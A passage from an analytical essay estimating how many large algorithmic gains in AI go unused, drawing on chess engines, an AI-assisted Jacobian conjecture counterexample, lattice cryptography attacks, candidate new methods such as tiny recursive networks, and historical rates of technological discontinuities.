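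The reverse experiment measures the gain more directly. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, a gain of about 1.5 times a year. A good home processor became about eight times faster over the same period. Hippke credits software with 50–70% of the rise in rating, although the tests covered only fast games.

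Chess programmers had plenty of incentive and data, but slow testing seems to have held them back. Developers now check a change to Stockfish by playing thousands of fast games. By Hippke's figures, a good PC in 2021 examined about 560 times as many positions per second as one from 1999, so a day of testing in 2021 would have taken about a year and a half on the older machine.

### A short counterexample

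The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in a list of numbers and use polynomials to compute another list. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points that lie very close together to the same place. The conjecture was that some polynomial map must then undo the original everywhere. Ludwig Kraus stated a two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general one in 1939.

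In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. It fits in one social media post. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same point. This takes minutes to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample by computer. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

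Finding the map was the hard part, because a blind search would almost certainly fail. Tao counts about 1,300 coefficients that must all equal zero, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 to adjust. Mathematicians later worked out a simpler explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and most cubics can be factored this way in three different ways, so three inputs give the same output. The remaining steps show that a suitable slice of this construction is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

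The algebra is old, so the ingredients for a disproof had probably been available since Keller's time. Mathematicians were also interested in the problem. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts failed proofs by well-known mathematicians and the problem's place on Stephen Smale's 1998 list for the next century. Belief in the conjecture may have led some of them to look for proofs, but it can't fully explain why a disproof took so long, since a passage from a 2015 book on Harvard's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* page describes the conjecture as suspected to be false in higher dimensions.

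### New attacks on lattice cryptography

Quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so cryptographers have been moving to systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To break many of these systems, an attacker has to recover hidden numbers from linear equations that contain small errors. Designers give the equations a repeating algebraic structure to keep keys short. The main problems with this structure are Ring-LWE, which dates from 2010, and Module-LWE.

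In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, that attacks both. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes its running time as quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows like n^(log n), far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. In an update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Aaronson adds that this holds only when the lattice's rank, another measure of its size, stays fixed. The time grows exponentially with a power of the rank.

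The new method doesn't help anyone attack a real system yet. A panel of cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking the current US standards with it takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. A hypothetical example shows how a method can be much faster at large sizes but slower at current ones. Suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes n^(log₂ n), multiplied by a fixed overhead of 2²⁰⁰. At n = 256, the new method takes 2²⁶⁴ steps and the old one takes 2²⁵⁶, so the old method is faster. At n = 512, the new method takes 2²⁸¹ steps and the old one takes 2⁵¹². The gain depends on scale much more strongly than the Transformer's does.

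Some people had suspected a weakness. Aaronson recalls asking in 2022 why the standards relied on structured lattices when larger keys would have avoided the risk. The obstacle was probably that the theory is difficult, since attackers have strong incentives and the idea needs no data.

An earlier result produced a gain at practical sizes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that its designers published in 2022. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack lowers the expected work of recovering the smallest key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Claude needed only about 60 hours to develop and verify it, which suggests that too few people had looked closely at HAWK.

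Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI also announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses that had always existed in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They haven't published the details, so the cases below leave out these weaknesses.

| Case | Ingredients available | Gain found | Size | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | Hardware in 1989, ideas by 2014 | By 2022 | At least 8.6-fold | Ideas that came from larger experiments |
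| Chess on a PC | Hardware in 1997 | About 2006 | 32-fold for 2013–2021 alone | Computation for testing |
| Jacobian conjecture | Probably by 1939 | 2026 | None, a yes-or-no answer | Huge search space |
| Structured lattices | About 2010 | 2026 | None at practical sizes, grows with n | Difficult theory |
| HAWK | 2022 | 2026 | 67 million-fold for the smallest key | Too few people looking |

### Counting the fields where little happened

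The table includes only fields that missed a gain, because people don't write about fields that missed nothing. This makes oversights look more common than they are, so the table shows that large ones happen but not how often. It also leaves out gains that people are still missing, which biases it the other way.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers 113 problems, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path. They were selected because they were considered important in 57 textbooks, not because their algorithms had improved. For each problem, the paper traces every improvement in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Just under half of the problems showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because somebody replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one.

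Problem size also mattered here. With 1,000 data points, 18% of the problems improved faster than hardware, compared with 30% at a million and 43% at a billion. The median problem improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at the three sizes. Over ten years, those rates compound to factors of 1.8, 4 and 12, although the actual improvements came in rare, large steps.

Some of the delays were short. In 1977, Ulf Grenander posed the problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, with a solution that took about n³ steps. By 1982, Joseph Kadane had found one that took about n steps. For a list of a million numbers, Kadane's solution takes about 10¹² times fewer steps, with no new hardware.

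Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers fewer fields but measures practical performance. Grace looked at logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning, and found that software gains were roughly 50–100% as large as hardware gains. The study also shows the selection problem, since programs entered in satisfiability contests improved by 5–15% a year, while surveys that picked their test problems afterwards reported much faster progress.

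Robin Hanson suggested on Overcoming Bias that software might keep pace with hardware because there may always be decent ideas for better algorithms, but people need faster computers to explore them. The chess and digit-reader cases fit this explanation, while Kadane's method and the Jacobian counterexample don't.

Machine learning has its own example of a search that found almost no gains. In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2016), Klaus Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music. They tuned each one separately, using 5,400 runs and about 15 years of processor time, and no variant was significantly better. This finding was right for variants of the LSTM but was little evidence about other designs, so a reader in 2016 who concluded that designs for processing sequences were close to their best would have been wrong. The Transformer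 appeared the next year, and Gundlach and colleagues put its gain over the LSTM at 77-fold for the budgets of the time.

### From cases to a rate

The number of unused gains at any moment is, on average, the rate at which gains become available multiplied by how long each goes unused. If one tenfold gain becomes available every ten years and goes unused for ten years, there is usually one available to find. If it goes unused for two years, there is one about a fifth of the time.

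Sherry and Thompson's sample gives a rough rate of tenfold gains for classical problems. In the 1970s, the best decade in the sample, researchers improved 34% of the problems already known. That is an upper figure, because some improvements were small. With a million data points, going from n^2.9 steps to n^2.8 saves a factor of four, while going from n² to n log n saves a factor of about 50,000. For a lower figure, suppose that each of the 14% of problems with transformative improvements had one big step, and that a typical problem had been around for 40 years. That comes to 3.5% a decade. The geometric mean of the two figures is about 11% a decade, so if gains typically go unfound for ten years, about one problem in nine would have a tenfold gain available.

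The same calculation can be done for AI using the gains already described. Between 2012 and 2024, the Transformer and reasoning training brought gains of about tenfold or more. The Transformer came about three years after researchers first used attention in translation, and OpenAI's o1 came 32 months after the paper on step-by-step prompting. Two gains in 12 years, each with a wait of about three years, give an average of 2/12 × 3 = 0.5 gains waiting at any time.

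The figure for AI is higher partly because AI covers many problems, including network design, optimization, data selection and post-training, and each can have its own missed gain. The figure is shaky because it depends on two events. It may be too high, because models may have been too small for reasoning training during part of the wait. It also leaves out gains that nobody has found, which may make it too low.

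### Adjusting for AI

AI has far more researchers than most of the textbook problems had, which should lower the estimate of unused gains. Heavy effort shortens the time it takes to find a missed gain. Chinchilla replaced the earlier scaling rule after two years, whereas chess players waited about nine years for a PC program as strong as Kasparov. Effort does not reduce the total still to be found in the same way, because many researchers can exhaust one approach without starting on another.

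The estimate should be lower for ideas that work in small models, as Muon did in the NanoGPT speedrun, because they are easy to test. It should be higher for methods that help only in very large runs, which few people can test.

AI companies gain so much from cheaper training runs that they probably won't overlook a tenfold saving in their current method for long. They have less reason to work on learning from very little data, so the estimate of remaining headroom should be higher there.

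Growth in training computation also raises the estimate. In Sherry and Thompson's sample, the share of problems whose algorithms improved faster than hardware was more than twice as large at a billion data points as at a thousand. If AI follows the same pattern, each increase in training computation makes more algorithmic ideas worthwhile.

The 2026 results raise the estimate of how much experts had missed until then. They also suggest that gains will be found sooner in future, now that a model can spend 60 hours on a problem few people have looked at.

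### Where the comparison fails

Automated search works best where checking takes little time and compute. Anyone can check in minutes whether a counterexample is right, but a better training method gives a noisy improvement that may take thousands of chips to confirm and may vanish at another scale. The same tools will therefore probably find large gains in AI training less easily than the Jacobian result suggests.

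Mathematicians also want more from a result than AI developers do. In Smithsonian's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University argues that the counterexample mostly shows there are a lot of polynomials, and that finding it matters much less than a proof would have. This objection has little force for AI, because a training method can save computation even if nobody understands it.

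Most differences between classical algorithms and machine learning make the classical record a pessimistic guide to how much machine learning can still improve. Sherry and Thompson counted only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and they ignored gains from approximation, lower memory use and spreading work across processors, all of which machine learning relies on. Algorithms for a classical problem can also reach a proven limit. Sorting by comparing pairs of items takes at least about n log n steps, for example, but nobody has proved a comparable limit for learning from text.

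However, classical improvements usually apply to every input, while a gain in AI may help with only some tasks. A tenfold gain in one part of training also reduces total compute by less than tenfold if the other parts use as much as before. A count of tenfold gains therefore overstates the total improvement.

The comparison suggests that about half an order of magnitude of algorithmic gain is available but unused at any time (0.5 unused gains of one order of magnitude each). This is weak evidence. It is enough to reject the idea that a well-staffed field has nothing left to find, but not to narrow the estimates of total headroom.

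## Judging candidates for large neglected ideas

The record of other fields suggests that AI often has a large unused gain available, but not which idea would deliver it. People have proposed many candidates, and their popularity is a poor guide. Five questions help to sort them:

1. What would the idea improve, and by what factor?
2. How much effort has it already had?
3. Why would capable people have missed it?
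4. Does it beat a well-tuned standard method in a small experiment?
5. Does the gain hold or grow in larger experiments?

The Transformer would have done well on the last two criteria in 2017. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he said was equivalent to about two of today's. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's gain also grew with scale.

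A good idea may show no benefit at first. Multi-query attention looked wasteful in small models, and poor tuning can hide a gain that grows with scale.

It is easier to check how much effort an idea already receives. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, separates "evolutions" of the current recipe from paradigm shifts. A very large research community, working with frontier-scale models, pursues evolutions such as continual learning and near-unlimited context. Paradigm shifts are larger changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures, and probably come when the current recipe reaches its ceiling. Genewein and colleagues think these shifts are nearly impossible to predict, but that this is no reason to ignore them. By this division, a popular topic like continual learning isn't neglected,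 although particular approaches to it might be.

### Small looping networks for puzzles

The candidate with the most thorough public testing is a family of very small networks that solve puzzles by running their internal state through the same few layers many times, which lets them do a lot of computation with few parameters. In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published one of these, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. Its design, inspired by the brain, combines a slow planner with a fast worker. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

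ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested the model and reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Replacing the two-part design with an ordinary Transformer of the same size gave a score within about 5 points of HRM's, without any tuning and with less computation. The refinement loop, in which the model revises its own draft answer, mattered much more. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

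HRM also can't attempt a puzzle that it didn't see in training. It receives a grid and an identification number, and learns during training which rule goes with which number. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 puzzles it would face, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%, so most of its ability came from fitting those particular puzzles. Training and running it cost a combined $1.48 per puzzle in the official test, so a network with few parameters isn't necessarily cheap to use.

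The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), dropped the biological motivation and used one network of about 7 million parameters. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public version that scored 40% by voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. It scored 29.25% with a single attempt and zero when given the wrong puzzle number. Its score was 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the last, so it did little step-by-step reasoning.

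Looping seems to help more on Sudoku. HRM solved 55.0% of a set of very hard Sudokus and TRM 87.4%, each after training on 1,000 puzzles. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, simplified the design again. TRM keeps separate states for its reasoning and its answer, and an earlier attempt to merge them had lowered its Sudoku score to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues merged them with the update rule

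new s = (1 − a) · s + a · f(s + x),

where s is the state (rescaled before it enters the network), x the puzzle, f the network's output, and a a rate that differs between parts of the state. Where a is 1, s holds only the latest output. Where a is 1/49, it averages over roughly the last 49 passes. The model reads its answer only from the slow parts, which discourages it from memorizing the training puzzles. With the same number of parameters and the same computation, this beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 8.4 on a set of pencil puzzles, and matched it on mazes. It also beat TRM's published score on ARC-AGI-1 by 5.4 points.

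Researchers had the ingredients by 2018, when the Universal Transformer ran a Transformer in a loop and learned when to stop. The gain on puzzles probably went unnoticed because few people were training tiny networks on them. The idea is no longer neglected. Glass and colleagues discuss more than twenty follow-ups to HRM and TRM, one of which solves 99.9% of the same Sudokus.

There is much less evidence on whether the gain holds at larger scale or outside puzzles. Sapient Intelligence has trained *HRM-Text-1B*, a language model with 1 billion parameters, about 37 times as many as the original HRM. It used structured public datasets, so the model's benchmark scores alone can't show a gain from the architecture. Showing one would require a comparison with an ordinary Transformer trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

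### Replacing the Transformer in language models

In a Transformer, every token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, and a text ten times longer needs a hundred times as much. In newer designs such as Mamba, computation grows only in proportion to the length, which Genewein and colleagues think could let systems process arbitrarily long material.

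In the strongest controlled comparison already described, Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM reached a lower loss than Transformers with the same computation, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. This gain, at moderate scale, is much smaller than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. One reader of an essay by Steven Byrnes argued that several recurrent designs match the Transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests a shared bottleneck. Another answered that the bottleneck may lie in the overall approach they share. Either way, changing only how a network combines tokens seems likely to bring modest savings, and many people are already working on it.

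### Learning from fewer examples

Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem with current models is that they generalize "dramatically worse than people". In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he conceded evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he inferred that people have a better learning method. He added that neurons may compute more than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to copy.

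CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, comes closest to learning from almost no data. It trains a network on a single puzzle, with no pretraining or outside data. According to ARC Prize, it solves about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The Sudoku networks learn from only 1,000 puzzles, but their developers make 1,000 altered copies of each. Glass and colleagues ran 65,104 training steps on batches of 768 puzzles, or about 50 million puzzle presentations. Like the Atari-playing system EfficientZero, these systems use more computation to learn from fewer examples, so they show little about how much computation better algorithms could save.

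The method may also be hard to extend to fields such as law. Swapping the digits 3 and 7 throughout a Sudoku always gives another valid Sudoku, but there is no similarly easy way to make many correct variants of a legal judgment.

Sutskever's most specific public suggestion is to use value functions in reinforcement learning. Developers now often grade a model only after it finishes a long attempt. A value function estimates how well the attempt is going along the way, so the model can learn thousands of steps before the end that an approach was bad. Patel objected that DeepSeek's developers had reported difficulty in learning such estimates, and Sutskever replied that deep learning should be able to learn them. He doesn't count value functions as a fundamental advance, because developers can do the same things without them, only more slowly. He gave no estimate of how much computation they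 would save.

### Learning after release

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release, so the model doesn't get better at a job by doing it. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls learning on the job the likely main driver of progress once AI reaches human level. He describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for every small task in every laboratory.

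The case for continual learning rests on what jobs require, not on a measured gain. Continual learning may have no compute equivalent, because a frozen model can't learn what happened at a company last week, however much compute was used to train it. Developers can supply some of that information through documents in the prompt or a searchable memory, so the fair comparison is with a frozen model that has both.

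Some evidence comes from puzzle solvers that adjust their parameters for each new task, an approach ARC Prize partly credits for the top scores in its 2024 and 2025 contests. But a useful worker has to carry lessons from one task to the next, and training HRM on 560 additional puzzles raised its score by only 10 points. Genewein and colleagues also require that new learning not erase old skills.

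Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt has since GPT-3. He guesses that human-level continual learning will take another 5 to 10 years. He also expects diminishing returns from deployment, because the first 1,000 copies of an AI consultant would learn a great deal and the next 1,000 would learn less.

### Brain-like learning algorithms

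Steven Byrnes makes the largest claim. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never scale to superintelligence and that a different method, closer to the learning algorithm of the brain's cortex, will. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train such a system to human level from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022.

A gaming GPU performs very roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 30 years of learning at human speed would take about 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2026 use about 1.3 × 10²⁷, so the claimed gain is about four orders of magnitude. The 10²³ figure is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a human lifetime. Byrnes says the guess rests on opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

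No experiment supports a gain of that size. Byrnes himself says neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do, and that the simulations behind some of them are toy models with no practical use. Learning rules modelled on biology have not matched standard training on large networks. HRM's two-part design was also meant to imitate the brain, but an ordinary Transformer did nearly as well in its place. The HRM result is evidence against that one loose analogy, not against an algorithm that nobody has worked out.

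| Candidate | Possible gain | Effort so far | Best small-scale evidence | Larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small looping networks | High puzzle scores with few parameters | More than 20 follow-ups since mid-2025 | 87.4% on hard Sudokus from 1,000 puzzles | Unclear; about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Recurrent language models | Lower loss, cheaper long texts | Large | xLSTM beats Transformers | Holds up to 7 billion parameters |
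| Fewer examples | Less data, not clearly less computation | Moderate | 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 from single puzzles | 4% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Continual learning | Skills that a frozen model lacks | Very large | Adaptation to single puzzles | Unclear |
| Brain-like algorithms | About 4 orders of magnitude | Decades of neuroscience | Toy simulations | None |

### Why nobody has found it already

Anson Ho of Epoch AI writes that improving models greatly without more training computation would take either ideas that scale unusually well or a great many smaller ones. He thinks both are probably hard to find, and asks, "otherwise, why haven't we found these innovations already?" But he can't rule them out, since a large workforce of very capable AI researchers might succeed where people haven't.

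Sutskever argues that most people stopped looking for new ideas. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies spent heavily on larger versions of one recipe because the returns were predictable. He told Dwarkesh Patel that AI is back in an age of research, "just with big computers", now that pretraining data is running short. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

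Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion to pursue other methods, so he has a stake in this view. Patel pointed out that people adopted the Transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger budgets, and asked how a smaller company would recognize the next one among 50 ideas. Sutskever answered that his company has enough computation to convince itself and others. The rush to follow HRM suggests that researchers quickly take up an unusual idea once someone publishes a good result. If that is typical, neglect mostly affects ideas that haven't yet produced one.

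Byrnes suggests that a first success might take a long time because a new method earns little money or attention until it can do something that language models can't, and they can already do a great deal. Cost may also have been an obstacle, since small groups could not have afforded many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime of learning until recently. One reader of his essay estimated that such an experiment, at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, costs about $200,000 now and will cost about $30,000 in five years.

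Byrnes also argues that a simple idea can be hard to find. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when he wrote the essay despite a large cash prize, though he thought the proof might turn out to be elegant. Another was causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. The Jacobian counterexample supports his argument, since it takes minutes to check but went unfound for decades.

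In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that forecasters don't need to settle any of this, because extrapolating from current language models should work even if they never reach human level. He thinks labs already have proposals for new methods but won't risk pursuing them while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects labs would try those methods within a few months and continue from there.

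Alexander also estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. If nothing as important as the Transformer has appeared for nine years, the chance that the wait lasts more than t further years is 9/(9 + t), which gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years. For something as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. These numbers depend heavily on which events one counts. Starting from the first reasoning models in 2024 would give much shorter waits.

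The case for extrapolating also depends on where past gains came from. Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains mostly to many small changes that add up, in which case steady progress would probably continue without a new paradigm. But in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule supplied 88% of the gain they could account for, which suggests that the trend can continue only if budgets keep growing or someone finds another large idea.

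### Ideas that laboratories keep secret

All five questions rely on public evidence, and the best-informed people often can't share what they know. When Patel asked how to build a system that learns as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that people no longer discuss this idea freely. He also said that value functions would come into use "if not already".

Secrecy can make an idea look neglected when it isn't, which leads outsiders to overestimate the remaining headroom. A leading laboratory may already use the idea, in which case its gain is part of today's performance. Or a laboratory may have tried it in a large run, seen it fail and published nothing. Alex Paino's remark that many ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones suggests that there are many such failures.

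What AI laboratories spend money on gives some clues about whether they have secret methods. In late 2025, they were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel argues that this would be pointless if their models could soon learn such skills on the job. He accepts that the evidence isn't conclusive, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it. But the spending makes it unlikely that a laboratory secretly had a system that could learn like a human at that time. A company that could train a human-level system on one gaming GPU would also have little reason to keep building enormous data centres. Outsiders therefore have a fair chance of noticing a secret method that gives models new abilities, but could easily miss one that halves the cost of training.

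Secrets may not last long among the leading companies. Patel notes that they keep overtaking one another, and suspects that hiring, rumours or reverse engineering spread whatever one of them finds. If so, the ideas most likely to be neglected are those that no leading company has tried, and outsiders can't be confident which ones those are.

No public experiment on these candidates shows a tenfold saving over a well-tuned Transformer on general tasks, so they add no firm orders of magnitude to the estimate. Byrnes's method would add about four orders of magnitude, but the evidence for it is mainly that the brain exists, which is already reflected in the brain benchmark.

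## Estimating the chance of a sudden jump from one idea

If one of the neglected ideas works, the consequences depend partly on how suddenly the gain reaches released models. A thousandfold gain spread over ten years makes the usual trend a little steeper, while the same gain in a single release could surprise competitors, governments and even the developer.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it exceeds ten years, large if it exceeds a hundred, and robust if it clearly departs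 from a well-established trend.

### Large jumps in other technologies

By its last major update, in 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade.

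That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It found a large, robust jump in 32% of them. The LessWrong essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* considers 50 technologies and estimates that 4 of them (8%) would pass the same test, but adds that even 8% may be too high.

Jumps were most common in features that were not the main purpose of a technology, such as the size of a ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 16 trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. For example, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air in the First World War, when the previous record was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but the army wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a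 gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

A technology can also cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster before they had the range to cross the Atlantic, and the first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that people could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles by watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes. A new AI method could likewise improve for years on small tasks before it overtakes language models, and people who follow only the best models would miss the warning.

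The measured size of a jump depends on the expected trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits the earlier ships better. Growth also tended to be faster after jumps. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump.

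### From the size of an idea to years of progress

In AI, effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the computation behind notable models. Epoch AI's eight-month halving time for software, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, adds a factor of 2.8. Together they give 11.6, or roughly ten. The value of an idea in years is then

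years = log₁₀(gain) / log₁₀(yearly growth).

A tenfold gain counts as one year of progress, so the Transformer's 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets counts as 1.9 years. A ten-year jump would need one idea to give a gain of 10 orders of magnitude, and the estimated distance to the effective limit of software is only about 13. A hundred-year jump would need 100 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and colleagues estimated only about 24 for software and hardware together, so AI can't have a "large" jump on this measure.

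| Gain from one idea | Years if growth is 4.6-fold | Years if growth is 10-fold | Years if growth is 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 77 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 4 | 2.4 |

The low growth rate combines 4.1-fold growth in computation with Whitfill's corrected software rate of 1.13. The high rate combines fivefold growth in computation with Ho's tenfold guess for software. A jump equals more years of progress when compared with software progress alone. At 2.7-fold a year, the Transformer's gain equals 4.4 years.

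Because the trend in AI is so steep, even a large jump equals only a few years of progress at the previous rate. Over roughly a thousand years, a kilogram of explosive went from matching about 0.5 kg of TNT to matching 2 kg, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 kg. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 7,000 years. The same 2,250-fold improvement in effective compute would equal only 3.4 years of progress. A jump in AI far below the ten-year threshold could therefore still change a great deal.

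### How often large ideas arrive

Most ideas are much smaller than that. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, often worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold and, very occasionally, about tenfold. He guessed that the total gain is about fourfold a year, which would take only one twofold idea and four 1.2-fold ideas (2 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 4.1). Ideas of ordinary size therefore contribute to the trend without causing a sudden jump.

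Byrnes suspects that some of these improvements only offset losses elsewhere. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time, moving to a larger cluster lowers this to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain, although it has only returned to its original rate with more chips.

Amodei doesn't say how often such ideas occur. Two ideas between 2012 and 2024, the Transformer and reasoning training, each gave a gain of about tenfold or more, which is one every six years. No single idea in that period gave a thousandfold gain at the budgets of its time, so the frequency of ideas with larger gains is a guess. The next table covers two cases, in which ideas with a tenfold larger gain are either 3 times or 10 times rarer. The chance of at least one idea of a given size in ten years is 1 − e^(−10/w), where w is the average wait for such an idea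 in years.

| Gain of at least | Years of progress | Average wait in years | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 81% |
| 100 | 2 | 18 to 60 | 15% to 43% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 54 to 600 | 2% to 17% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 162 to 6,000 | 0.2% to 6% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | over 100,000 | under 0.01% |

Two events can't support precise numbers, but they make a ten-year jump look extremely unlikely under either assumption.

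### How much arrives at once

Finding an idea and releasing a model that fully uses it are separate steps. Users got part of the benefit of reasoning training before o1 by asking older models to reason step by step. After o1's release, developers took most of a year to scale up the method. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that every company was still spending little on this kind of reinforcement learning, and that raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. By July, xAI was apparently using as much computation for it as for pretraining.

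An idea might be worth a factor of 100, or two years of progress. If weaker versions have already delivered a factor of 10, one year of progress is left. If developers then need two releases to scale the method up, the first release is about six months ahead of the trend. If nobody has used a weaker version and the first release applies the method fully, that release is two years ahead.

How much of an idea's gain arrives in the first release matters more than how often such ideas appear. If the whole gain arrives at once, an idea with a tenfold gain is enough to put a single release a year ahead of the trend, and the table gives an 81% chance of one within ten years. If only a quarter of the gain, on a log scale, arrives in the first release, the idea needs a 10,000-fold gain, and the chance falls to between 0.2% and 6%. Nobody has published measurements of how much of a typical gain arrives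 at once.

### Breaks in the AI record

The Transformer was at most a modest break from trend. Hernandez and Brown measured a 61-fold gain in translation over three years, when ordinary software progress of 2.7-fold a year would have given about 20-fold. That puts the Transformer about three times ahead of trend, or roughly one year of software progress, compared with nearly two in the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Both estimates are rough, and the 2.7-fold rate already includes the Transformer's own contribution.

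The first reasoning models seem to have steepened the trend in AI capabilities, producing a gain that built up over two years rather than a sudden jump. At the rate Epoch AI's capability index has risen since April 2024, two years add 30 points, 14 more than at the old rate, which puts models 1.75 years ahead of the old trend. Part of that lead came from larger budgets. A fit with two slopes could hide a small jump where the lines meet.

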